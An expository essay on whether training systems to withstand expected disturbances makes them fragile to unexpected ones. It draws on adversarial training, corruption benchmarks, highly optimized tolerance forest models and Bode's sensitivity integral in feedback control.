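# Does training agents to withstand expected disturbances make them more fragile to unexpected ones?

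## What the question asks and how an answer is measured

A robust system keeps working when conditions change or a part fails. Designers usually build in robustness against particular disturbances. Many engineers and complexity scientists have argued that the better a system withstands the disturbances its designers expected, the more fragile it becomes to unexpected ones. The reinforced cockpit door is a well-documented example.

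Regulators mandated reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On the Airbus A320, the door resists small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry. Its designers also planned for the pilots losing consciousness. Cabin staff can enter an emergency code that unlocks the door for five seconds if nobody in the cockpit reacts within 15 seconds. A pilot can override the code by moving a switch to LOCK, which disables the keypad for five minutes. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend into the Alps and kept the door locked. The voice recorder picked up violent blows on the door, but nobody got in, and all 150 people on board died. The *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French air-safety authority, traces the design to an assumption that threats would come from outside the cockpit. A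 weaker door would have given the captain a chance of breaking through.

Does the same thing happen to trained machines? If engineers train an agent to withstand the disturbances they expect, does it become more fragile to the ones they don't?

The question cannot be answered until its terms are specified. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that any claim of robustness must name the system, the property that should hold steady, the measure of steadiness and the set of perturbations. A system can be robust to one set of perturbations and fragile to another, a pattern they call "robust yet fragile". *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) builds on their definition and gives "Are bacteria robust?" as an example of a question that leaves too much unspecified.

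The *perturbation set* is the list or range of disturbances that a system's makers designed or trained it to withstand. For the cockpit door, the set contained armed intruders and unconscious pilots. A *hardened system* is one whose makers wanted it to perform well under every disturbance in its perturbation set, and a *novel failure* is a failure caused by a disturbance outside that set. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, turned the engineers' suspicion into a mathematical model in which optimisation makes a system robust to the hazards it was designed for and hypersensitive to others.

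### How learned systems acquire their behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through a series of simple layers, and produces an answer such as "stop sign". During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers on many examples with the correct ones and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Developers want a low average loss over every input the network might ever receive, but they cannot compute that average. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers have only a finite sample of inputs, so they minimise the average loss over that sample instead.

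Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled examples with trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot. It then takes an action, such as a push from each motor, and receives a reward, such as the distance the robot has just walked. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy's weights to maximise the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

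Either way, the network fits the conditions it trained in. A difference between those conditions and the ones it is used in is called a *distribution shift*. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives the example of a network that is trained on images of traffic signs from places where it rarely snows and later has to recognize the same signs in a blizzard. A shift can occur naturally, as in this example, or deliberately, as when an attacker alters an image to mislead the network.

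### Hardening as an optimisation problem

One common way to make an agent robust is *domain randomisation*, which randomly varies the simulator's physics or appearance during training. If floor friction changes every episode, a walking policy that works at only one friction value earns little reward, so training moves the agent away from it.

Another is *adversarial training*, in which the training examples or opponents are ones chosen to make the current model fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

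$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of the formula, an attacker takes an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and finds the change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of this worst loss over inputs drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, the attack starts at a random point in $\mathcal{S}$ and takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step leaves it. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered inputs, and the process repeats.

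If training drove the worst loss close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ would fool the network. This guarantee would cover only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, and real networks do not fully achieve it even there. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 46% of images correctly against their strongest attack. The other 54% reflect incomplete hardening against a disturbance that the trainers had foreseen, so they are not novel failures and should not count as evidence for the engineers' thesis.

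Domain randomisation minimises the average loss over randomly drawn disturbances, whereas adversarial training minimises the maximum loss. Under domain randomisation, a difficult draw that comes up once in a thousand episodes therefore has little influence on the agent's weights. In adversarial training, the adversary can alter what the agent observes, as in experiments on agents that play Atari video games, or act as an opponent in the same game.

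The perturbation set needs a size limit, since an attacker who can change an image without restriction can replace it entirely. Researchers mostly use one of three measures of size. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. The ℓ2 size is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. The limit is usually written ε.

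A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. In an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, an ℓ2 size of 1 and an ℓ1 size of 100. Shifting one pixel by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 on all three. If a network is trained only to withstand changes of ℓ∞ size up to 0.01, its training covers the shift to every pixel, but the single-pixel shift is an unexpected disturbance, even though it is far smaller by the ℓ1 measure.

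A perturbation set needs to specify a range of strengths as well as the kind of disturbance, because robustness at one strength may not carry over to another. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, made ten noisy versions of a set of handwritten digit images, each noisier than the last. They trained many small networks on clean digits and the lightest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods intended to help networks generalise. They then selected the models that did best at noise level 4. At level 5, the average accuracy of those models was more than 10% lower, and models that did best under mild noise often did significantly worse than others under strong noise. The gap was smaller for larger networks but did not disappear. Training on strongly altered images sometimes protected a network against every weaker alteration and sometimes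 made it worse at them.

### Carry-over, no carry-over and net harm

Suppose an agent scores 90 out of 100 when nothing disturbs it, 20 under disturbance A and 60 under disturbance B. Its developers then train it to withstand only disturbance A. It now scores 85 undisturbed and 70 under A. Three outcomes are possible for its score under B.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
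| Unhardened | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Hardened against A, with carry-over | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Hardened against A, no carry-over | 85 | 70 | 60 |
| Hardened against A, net harm | 85 | 70 | 40 |

*Carry-over* means that hardening against one disturbance also improves performance under another that was absent from training. *No carry-over* means that performance under the untrained disturbance matches the baseline's, and *net harm* means that it falls below the baseline's. Only net harm supports the strong claim that hardening creates fragility. No carry-over supports the much weaker claim that protection is narrow, though people easily confuse the two. Identifying net harm requires comparing the hardened agent with the baseline. The agent in the carry-over row still does worse under B than undisturbed, so someone who watched only that agent might conclude that training against A had made it brittle,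 even though it scored ten points higher under B than the baseline.

How much we can learn from a result depends on how different B is from A. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) treats two kinds of image corruption as overlapping when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. Carry-over between overlapping corruptions is unsurprising and is little evidence of carry-over to a very different disturbance. B is also unexpected only in relation to the agent's training, because a researcher has to think of it before running the test. No experiment fully avoids this problem, and Ben Braiek and Khomh accept that chosen distortions serve as proxies for shifts nobody has foreseen.

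### Level, drop and the choice of baseline

Suppose one system's score falls from 95 to 60 under a disturbance, and another's falls from 80 to 58. The first is the better choice for use under that disturbance because it still scores two points higher. But the second appears more robust when robustness is measured by the points lost (22 against 35) or by the disturbed score divided by the undisturbed one (0.73 against 0.63).

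In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and compression artefacts, each at five strengths. They scored each network's errors on the corrupted images as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made clearly fewer errors than AlexNet. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNets in how much a network's error rose from clean to corrupted images.

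Net harm has to be judged by the level, because the claim concerns how the agent performs under B. The drop is still useful for finding the cause. If the hardened agent in the table had scored 55 under B, that would be net harm of five points. But it also scored five points lower than the unhardened agent with no disturbance, so both agents would have dropped by 30 points. The most likely explanation would be that hardening lowered performance in general, and there would be no reason to suspect a new weakness to B in particular. With its actual score of 40, the hardened agent drops by 45 points, which a general loss of performance doesn't fully explain.

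The comparison so far has been with an unhardened agent, but a hardened agent can often also be compared with one trained evenly over many kinds of disturbance, using the same computing time, data and network capacity. If the evenly trained agent scores 68 under B, the hardened agent that scores 60 does no worse than the unhardened agent but eight points worse than the evenly trained one. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first shows whether hardening does damage, and the second whether concentrating the effort was wise.

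The choice of baseline can determine whether the same model, on the same test, appears to have been harmed or helped by hardening. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe two measures from Taori and colleagues. *Relative robustness* is the improved model's accuracy under the shift minus the original model's. *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary data, based on a large group of other models. If a hardened model scores 85 on ordinary data and 58 under B, and the original scored 90 and 60, the hardened model's relative robustness is minus two. If models that score 85 on ordinary data typically score 54 under B, its effective robustness is plus four.

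### More frequent failures and more severe ones

After the Germanwings crash, the French investigation agency, BEA, considered several changes to the cockpit door, including fingerprint access for the crew and moving the door behind the lavatory so that pilots would not need to leave the secure area. It recommended none of them because each either weakened security or added cost for little or no security benefit, and it judged attacks from the cabin the greater risk. Hardening can do net harm under one disturbance and still be the right choice overall if it protects against a greater risk.

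For example, suppose the agent in the last row of the table faces A in 20% of episodes, B in 1%, and no disturbance in the rest. It then averages 75.7 without hardening and about 81.6 with it, although the hardened agent does 20 points worse whenever B appears. If B became common, the ranking would reverse. An average over disturbances always depends on a guess about how often each will occur, and very little evidence supports that guess for disturbances nobody has foreseen.

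The severity of failures is separate from their frequency. Under B, one agent might score 60 in every episode while another scores 100 in six episodes out of ten and zero in the other four. Their means are identical, but if zero means that a robot has fallen down a staircase, the second agent is more dangerous. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* treats mean impact, maximum impact and the probability of a low impact as separate measures of robustness. The distinction matters for the engineers' thesis, which in its usual form predicts fewer failures, some of them very large. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) attributes the large losses in highly optimized systems to the same design preference that keeps everyday losses small and predictable. A researcher who records only an agent's mean score could miss that pattern and report an improvement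 while the worst episodes were getting worse.

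## Protection concentrated where trouble is expected

The theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) explains how optimisation could make a system fragile. A designer has a limited amount of protection and a forecast of where trouble will arise. To minimise the average loss, the designer puts most of the protection where most of the trouble is expected and little elsewhere. If trouble later arises in the places with little protection, the losses there are large.

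Carlson and Doyle developed the idea with a model forest in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They warn that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Its advantage is that every step of the argument is simple enough to check.

### The model forest

The forest is a square grid of cells, 32 by 32 in their examples, and each cell either holds a tree or stays empty. One spark lands on one cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads to the trees directly above, below and to either side, then to their neighbours, until it has burned the whole connected cluster. The *yield* is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

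$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of cells with trees before the fire and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share that burns. Each cell the forester leaves empty means one fewer tree, but a closed line of empty cells forms a firebreak that fire cannot cross.

Suppose the forester plants at random and controls only the density. In a sparse forest, the trees form small separate clusters and fires stay small. Above a critical density, a single cluster stretches across the whole forest. As the density rises further, the yield falls towards zero, because almost any spark burns almost everything. A randomly planted forest therefore yields the most near the critical density, with much of its land empty.

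A forester who knows where sparks are likely to land can do much better. If she knew exactly which cell the spark would hit, she would leave that cell empty and no trees would burn. If every cell were equally likely to be hit, the best firebreaks would divide the forest into equal patches. Carlson and Doyle studied the cases in between. In their examples, sparks are most common in the top left corner and quickly become rarer farther from it, like the tail of a bell curve.

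Their main method starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. It searches only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts but reaches yields above 0.9 on the 32 by 32 grid. In theory, the best yield approaches 1 as the grid grows. The resulting layout has compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty cells, with small patches near the dangerous corner and large ones far from it.

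This forest is much denser than the best random one and has smaller fires on average, but Carlson and Doyle identify two weaknesses. One is that if a tree grows in a single cell of a firebreak, fire can spread through it into the next patch. A random forest has no such weak points, and small changes to it don't change the distribution of fire sizes.

The optimised forest is also vulnerable to a change in where sparks land. Carlson and Doyle considered what would happen to a forest optimised for a bell curve of sparks if the sparks fell uniformly instead. Each patch's chance of being hit would then be proportional to its area, so a patch twice as large would burn twice as often. They report that the frequency of fires now increases with their size, whereas the largest fires had been the rarest. They cite an unpublished calculation for this. They give no yield under uniform sparks, so the result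 shows that the forest is sensitive to the change but not whether it would do worse than a random or evenly divided forest.

### The best size for a patch

Answering that requires a formula for the best layout, which *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives by replacing the grid with continuous land of total area 1. Let $p$ be the density of sparks at a point, so that $p = 1$ everywhere if sparks fall evenly, and let $s$ be the area of the patch around that point. A spark there burns the whole patch, so the average loss is $p \times s$ added up over the whole forest.

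Smaller patches reduce that loss but need more firebreak. A square patch of area $s$ has four sides of length $\sqrt{s}$ and shares each with a neighbour, so its own share of the firebreaks is $2\sqrt{s}$ long. If firebreaks have width $a$, they take up $2a\sqrt{s}$ of land per patch, or $2a/\sqrt{s}$ per unit of forest. A factor $g$, close to 1, allows for patches of other shapes. In $d$ dimensions, the same reasoning gives

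$$Y = 1 - \int p\,s \; - \; d\,ag\int s^{-1/d}$$

where the first integral is the average loss to fire and the second is the land lost to firebreaks.

The forester can choose the best $s$ separately at each point by making $p\,s + d\,ag\,s^{-1/d}$ as small as possible. At the minimum, a slightly larger patch would add exactly as much fire loss as it saved in firebreak. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = ag\,s^{-(1+1/d)}$, and therefore

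$$s = \left(\frac{ag}{p}\right)^{d/(d+1)}$$

In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3. Where sparks are eight times as dense, the best patches are a quarter of the size.

This formula also explains the large fires. Newman and colleagues show that for a broad range of spark distributions, including bell curves, fire sizes follow a power law, so multiplying the size by ten always divides the frequency by the same factor. In a two-dimensional forest with a bell curve of sparks, fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times rarer. Very large fires would be far rarer than that if fire sizes also followed a bell curve. The forecast contains very few sparks far from the dangerous corner, but the optimal layout makes the patches there so large that big fires still account for a noticeable share of the total.

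How well these power laws fit data depends on the version of the model. Newman and colleagues note that records of real forest fires show a much flatter curve, on which fires ten times as large are only about three times rarer. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, attribute the difference to how many barriers the designer can build. When barriers are sparse, their model gives the flatter curve and fits the wildfire data well.

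However, a good fit to this curve is not evidence that hardening creates fragility to the unexpected. All the fires in the calculation come from sparks that the forester foresaw, and every firebreak stays intact. She accepted a few very large fires in exchange for a higher average yield. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* adds that the heavy tail disappears if sparks fall uniformly or only within a small region, even though the forester is still optimising. Testing the engineers' thesis requires laying out the forest first and then changing where sparks tend to fall.

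### When the sparks move

Take a two-dimensional forest with $ag = 0.001$, which corresponds to square patches separated by firebreaks one-thousandth as wide as the forest. The forester expects 90% of sparks in one half, the busy half, and 10% in the other, the quiet half. The spark density is then $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ in the busy half and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ in the quiet half. The formula gives the following patch sizes:

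$$s_{\text{busy}} = (0.001/1.8)^{2/3} \approx 0.0068 \qquad s_{\text{quiet}} = (0.001/0.2)^{2/3} \approx 0.0292$$

The busy half has about 74 small patches and the quiet half has 17 large ones. The expected loss is $0.9 \times 0.0068 + 0.1 \times 0.0292 \approx 0.0090$, or 0.9% of the forest, and firebreaks take up another 1.8%. A forester who ignored the forecast could use the same amount of firebreak to make about 81 equal patches, and every spark would then burn one patch, or 1.23% of the forest.

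The table shows the average share of the forest that burns if the forecast is right, if sparks spread out evenly, and if they switch halves.

| Forest | 90% of sparks in the busy half | Sparks spread evenly | 90% of sparks in the quiet half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firebreaks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even firebreaks | 0.0123 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Firebreaks tuned to the forecast | 0.0090 | 0.0180 | 0.0270 |

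When the sparks switch halves, the tuned forest loses three times as much as its forester expected and more than twice as much as the even forest, so tuning does net harm compared with an even design. It does no net harm compared with leaving the forest undefended, since an undefended forest loses everything wherever the spark lands. The undefended forest would still count as perfectly robust if robustness were measured only by how much losses rise when the sparks move, because its losses don't change.

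HOT describes damage that occurs because protection is missing where it turns out to matter, but not damage that the protection itself causes. A firebreak takes up land but never makes a fire larger, so even a badly placed set of firebreaks is better than none if a spark lands. The Germanwings door, by contrast, kept out the people who were trying to save the aircraft.

Concentrating the firebreaks also explains little of the sensitivity to a missing firebreak cell. A gap that joins two patches raises the expected loss by at most about 0.0004 in the tuned forest, while a gap in the busy half of the even forest raises it by about 0.0005. Any forest that depends on firebreaks is vulnerable to gaps in them, whether or not they were placed using a forecast.

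Tuning may still be sensible. Compared with the even forest, the tuned forest loses 0.0033 less if the forecast is right and 0.0147 more if the sparks switch halves. If those are the only two possibilities, the tuned forest has the lower average loss as long as the chance of a switch is below about 18%.

The harm from a wrong forecast grows quickly as the forester becomes more confident in it. Suppose she expects 99% of sparks in the busy half. Each patch in the quiet half grows to 0.136 of the forest, and the expected loss falls slightly, to 0.0076. But if the sparks switch halves, the loss is 0.134, compared with 0.017 for an even forest with the same total firebreak. Moving from a 90% forecast to a 99% one therefore reduces the expected loss by about a seventh of one per cent of the forest if the forecast is right, but makes the loss five times as large if the sparks switch halves.

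### Giving up a little yield to avoid disasters

Newman and colleagues object to maximising yield even when the forecast is right, because it allows ruinous fires too often. They compare it with a well-known result about gambling, in which the strategy that maximises total return eventually bankrupts the gambler with certainty. Their alternative is called COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations". The forester still has a fixed amount of firebreak, but she now maximises the average of a utility function that gives extra weight to large losses:

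$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as minimising the average loss, so COLD becomes HOT. Lower values of $\alpha$ represent a more cautious forester. If $\alpha$ is below zero, losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

The cautious forester moves some firebreaks from the areas where fires start most often to divide the largest patches. In the resulting distribution, which Newman and colleagues derive, small fires follow the same power law as before, but large ones are much rarer. For negative $\alpha$, the probability of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest. In simulations on a 128 by 128 grid, the average yield was 0.904 for HOT, 0.900 for $\alpha = -3$ and 0.888 for $\alpha = -5$, so avoiding the worst fires lowered the yield by less than two percentage points. Newman and colleagues note that the loss could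 be larger in other models, or in their continuous model when firebreaks are expensive.

Those results are all for sparks that fall where the forester expected. Newman and colleagues conjecture that COLD designs will also withstand sparks that fall in a different pattern and flaws in the firebreaks. They reason that the largest patches are smaller, so a spark that lands in one burns less, and a gap in the firebreak between two of them exposes a smaller area. They neither prove nor simulate this.

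In the two-halves forest, the COLD rule reduces the loss after a switch, as the conjecture predicts, but most of the net harm remains. If the forester plans for 90% of sparks in the busy half, keeps the same total firebreak and applies the rule with $\alpha = -5$, the quiet patches shrink only from 0.0292 to 0.0276. The loss after a switch is then 0.0256, compared with 0.0270 for HOT and 0.0123 for the even forest. The rule has a larger effect in the forest planned for 99%, where the loss after a switch falls from 0.134 to 0.098, but the even forest loses only 0.017. Caution about large losses reduces the damage only where the patches are already large, and the COLD forester still believes the original forecast.

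Carlson and Doyle mention a simpler precaution that engineers often use, stopping short of the maximum yield. They note that designers who accept some loss of yield can make a system robust to additional problems, such as flaws or several sparks at once.

### Many foresters instead of one

In HOT, a single designer controls the whole system, but most large systems, including the internet and the electricity grid, are built by many parties who mainly look after their own share. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a forest of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots and gave each plot to a separate player. The number of players ranged from one, which is ordinary HOT, to 16,384, or one per cell. Each player tried to maximise the number of trees surviving on their own plot, minus a planting cost, without regard for the neighbours.

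The players repeatedly adjusted their plots in response to one another. The aim was to approximate a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own plot. Lightning was most likely in the top left corner, so a single player put most of the firebreaks there and left most of the remaining forest without any. With four players, the other three could not rely on the owner of the dangerous corner to stop fires from spreading, so they built firebreaks too. With 16 players, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly, with little relation to where lightning was likely to strike.

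Vorobeychik and colleagues then moved the centre of the lightning to random places, 30 to 80 times for each forest, and averaged the results. Forests with 16 to 1,024 players were significantly less fragile to the move than the single-player forest. Under the original lightning, the combined result for fewer than 256 players stayed fairly close to the best possible across a wide range of settings. Forests with 16 to just below 256 players therefore withstood the unexpected lightning better and gave up little performance under the expected lightning.

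Adding players improved the forest only up to a point. With 4,096 players and free planting, almost nothing survived even the expected lightning, because each player ignored the danger their own trees posed to everyone else. Such a forest has little left to lose when the lightning moves, so a small drop in survival is not evidence of robustness.

The fire size that only one fire in ten exceeded also rose consistently with the number of players. Yet forests with larger extreme fires coped better in these simulations when the lightning moved, because their firebreaks were more evenly spread. This complicates the reasoning behind COLD, in which smaller extreme fires go together with robustness to a changed forecast. The size of a system's extreme losses under expected conditions is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to unexpected ones.

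### What the argument assumes

*Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) restates the argument about trees as a general problem of allocating resources to limit losses in an uncertain environment. The argument applies to a learned system only if the system's protection is limited enough to force trade-offs, training allocates that protection almost optimally, and the range of expected disturbances is narrow.

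A budget is binding if extra protection against one disturbance leaves less for the others. For a learned system, the budget might be the size of the network, the number of training examples or the computing time. Manning and colleagues consider both a fixed limit on resources and a penalty for using them, and find that this choice affects the sizes of the losses less than the amount of resources available does. If firebreaks were ten times narrower in the forest planned for 90%, the forester would build more of them. After a switch, the tuned forest would then lose 0.58% and the even one 0.27%. The tuned forest would still lose about twice as much, but the difference would shrink from 1.5% of the forest to 0.3%. With enough firebreaks everywhere, net harm would be too small to matter. In feedback control, by contrast, a theorem called Bode's integral sets a budget that extra resources cannot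 enlarge.

Protection in the forest model is also local, so a firebreak in the busy half does nothing for a patch deep in the quiet half. If a single measure protected the whole forest, such as a species of tree that burned less easily, the forester could spend everything on the expected sparks and still be better prepared for unexpected ones. That benefit would offset the protection lost by concentrating the budget, and could outweigh it. The forest model rules this possibility out, so it cannot show how often it happens in learned systems.

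The next condition is that optimisation has removed any spare protection. A careless forester may leave firebreaks where the forecast does not justify them. These lower the expected yield but help if sparks start landing in other places. The forests with a few dozen competing players had this extra protection, because their owners built firebreaks that a single optimiser would have removed. However, the problem can appear even when optimisation is imperfect. Adding one tree at a time checks very few layouts and still produces the characteristic pattern of small and large patches. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* found that even a modest amount of design raises the yield well above that of a random forest.

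A designer's forecast can be narrow because she is overconfident or because she has seen too few examples. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) studied the second case by replacing the forester with mutation and natural selection. The organisms were forests of 16 by 16 cells. Survival depended on average yield over every possible spark for one type, the "tortoises", and on yield after a single spark in each generation for the other, the "hares". The sparks came from the same distribution for both types, and most fell in the top left corner.

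Over many generations without a spark in the opposite corner, the hares lost their firebreaks there and filled the space with trees. They outcompeted the tortoises for long periods. Then a rare spark would land in that corner and reduce the hares' yield below the level needed to survive. Almost all the hares would die, while the tortoises lived. The environment had not changed, but the hares had adapted to recent sparks, which did not include the rare ones.

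In a further experiment, which Zhou and colleagues describe as unpublished, organisms evolved in separate habitats and could migrate between them. Those in habitats where sparks fell uniformly developed an even grid of firebreaks. These generalists did worse than specialists in habitats where sparks were concentrated, but almost never suffered a large extinction. The specialists eventually died out after a rare spark, and generalists moved into the empty habitat. Their descendants then evolved into specialists, and the cycle repeated.

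A designer can deliberately plan for a wider forecast than she believes. In the two-halves forest, suppose the forester believes that 90% of sparks will fall in the busy half but plans for 70%, using the same total firebreak. If her belief is right, she loses 0.0102 of the forest instead of 0.0090. If the sparks switch halves, she loses 0.0160 instead of 0.0270. Planning for 70% therefore removes about three-quarters of the extra loss relative to the even forest when the sparks switch, and increases her loss by about 0.1% of the forest when her belief is right. It also helps far more than the COLD rule did in the same forest, because it changes the forecast she plans for, while the COLD rule changes only how much she dislikes large fires.

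The forester could also keep updating her forecast and move her firebreaks as the places where sparks land change. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* points out that a system that adapts continuously can stay close to the optimum if its environment changes slowly enough. She would then suffer net harm only when those places changed faster than she could rebuild.

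## A conservation law in feedback control

In the model forest, even a badly placed firebreak never makes a fire larger. In feedback control, however, a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies has to do worse at others, because a theorem from the 1940s shows that the net suppression across all frequencies is fixed.

### How feedback can make a disturbance worse

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares that with what the system should be doing, and acts to reduce the difference. For example, a controller can hold a drone at a set height in gusty wind. If the air pushes the drone down slowly, the controller detects the drop and speeds up the rotors in time to cancel most of it. If the gusts alternate quickly, the extra thrust arrives late. When it is half a cycle late, the wind has already reversed, so the thrust pushes the drone the same way as the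 wind.

Engineers therefore treat a disturbance as a sum of sine waves and ask what the controller does to each frequency. They measure frequency in radians per second, and 10 rad/s is about 1.6 cycles per second. Let $d$ be the height error that a gust would cause without feedback, and $y$ the error that remains with it. The controller and the drone together turn the error $y$ into a correction $-Ly$. The *loop gain* $L$ is a complex number at each frequency, which captures both the strength of the correction and its timing. Then $y = d - Ly$, and so

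$$S = \frac{y}{d} = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

This ratio $S$ is the *sensitivity function*. A strong, prompt correction with $L = 9$ gives $S = 0.1$, so a tenth of the disturbance remains. A correction that is half as strong as the error and arrives half a cycle late has $L = -0.5$ and $S = 2$, so feedback doubles the disturbance. At $L = -1$, the loop sustains the error without any further disturbance and is on the edge of instability.

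The distance between $L$ and $-1$ is $1/|S|$, and its smallest value over all frequencies is the *stability margin*. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives 1/2 to 3/4 as the typically recommended margin. At a high peak in $|S|$, the loop amplifies disturbances, and because the margin is small, a small error in the designer's model of the drone could make the loop unstable.

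### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, who was working on feedback amplifiers, showed that

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency and the $p_i$ are the unstable poles of $L$. A pole describes one of the system's natural motions without feedback. If a pole is a real number $p$, a small deviation changes over time as $e^{pt}$, so it dies away if $p$ is negative and grows if $p$ is positive. Poles with a positive real part are unstable. A stick balanced on a hand has one.

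The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the system has no unstable poles, the integral is zero, so the areas of reduction and amplification are equal. Unstable poles make the integral positive, so there is more amplification than reduction. Engineers call this tradeoff the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

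The theorem requires the loop to be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and its behaviour must not change over time. The loop must also be stable with the controller running, and $L$ must have at least two more poles than zeros, which means that it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. The last condition excludes loops such as $L = k/s$, which has one pole and no zeros and reduces disturbances at every frequency. Physical loops are rarely that simple, because motors and sensors add lags.

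If two controllers stabilise the same drone and neither has unstable poles of its own, both integrals are zero, so a controller that suppresses slow gusts better than the other must do worse at some other frequency. This is net harm in the strict sense. The designer can choose the frequencies at which it occurs but cannot eliminate it.

Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth at every frequency up to 10 rad/s, and the controller has no effect above 50 rad/s. The lower band contributes $10 \times \ln 0.1 = -23.0$ to the integral. The 40 rad/s in between must contribute $+23.0$, so $\ln|S|$ averages 0.576 there. The geometric mean of the amplification in that band is then $e^{0.576} = 1.78$, and the peak is at least that high. If the plant (the system under control) has an unstable pole at 1 rad/s, the required value of the integral rises by $\pi$ and the geometric mean rises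 to 1.92.

| Disturbances up to 10 rad/s cut to | Mean amplification, stable plant | Mean amplification, unstable pole at 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| One tenth | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| One hundredth | 3.16 | 3.42 |

In the last row, the stability margin is below one third, which is smaller than is usually recommended. Hardening the loop further against slow disturbances has also made it less tolerant of errors in the model.

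Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the disturbances. For the stable plant with the cut to a tenth, suppose the amplification is spread evenly between 10 and 50 rad/s. The controller then lowers the average squared error if less than about 31% of the disturbance's power lies in that band. If the power is equal at all frequencies up to 50 rad/s, the controller makes the average squared error about two and a half times what it would be without feedback.

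### Why bandwidth makes the cost real

The integral runs to infinity, so in principle the designer could spread the amplification over enough frequencies to make it negligible at each one. If the controller in the example could act up to 1,000 rad/s, the mean amplification would be only 1.02. In practice, slow motors, structural vibration and limited sampling rates restrict how far the amplification can be spread. Stein (1989) emphasised these limits in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture on Bode's result. As Grauer recounts, Stein used the term *available bandwidth* for the highest frequency at which a designer can still control the system as intended.

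Stein's example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable in pitch. He approximated $|S|$ by a line that rises up to a frequency $\Omega_1$, stays at its peak $M$ until the available bandwidth $\Omega_a$, and then equals 1. For one unstable pole $p$, Bode's integral gives

$$M = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right)$$

With $p = 6$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 40$ rad/s, the peak is 1.73. A peak that high guarantees a phase margin of only about 34 degrees, while military specifications required 45. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Design teams had argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong, and Stein thought this short calculation would have spared them much of the dispute.

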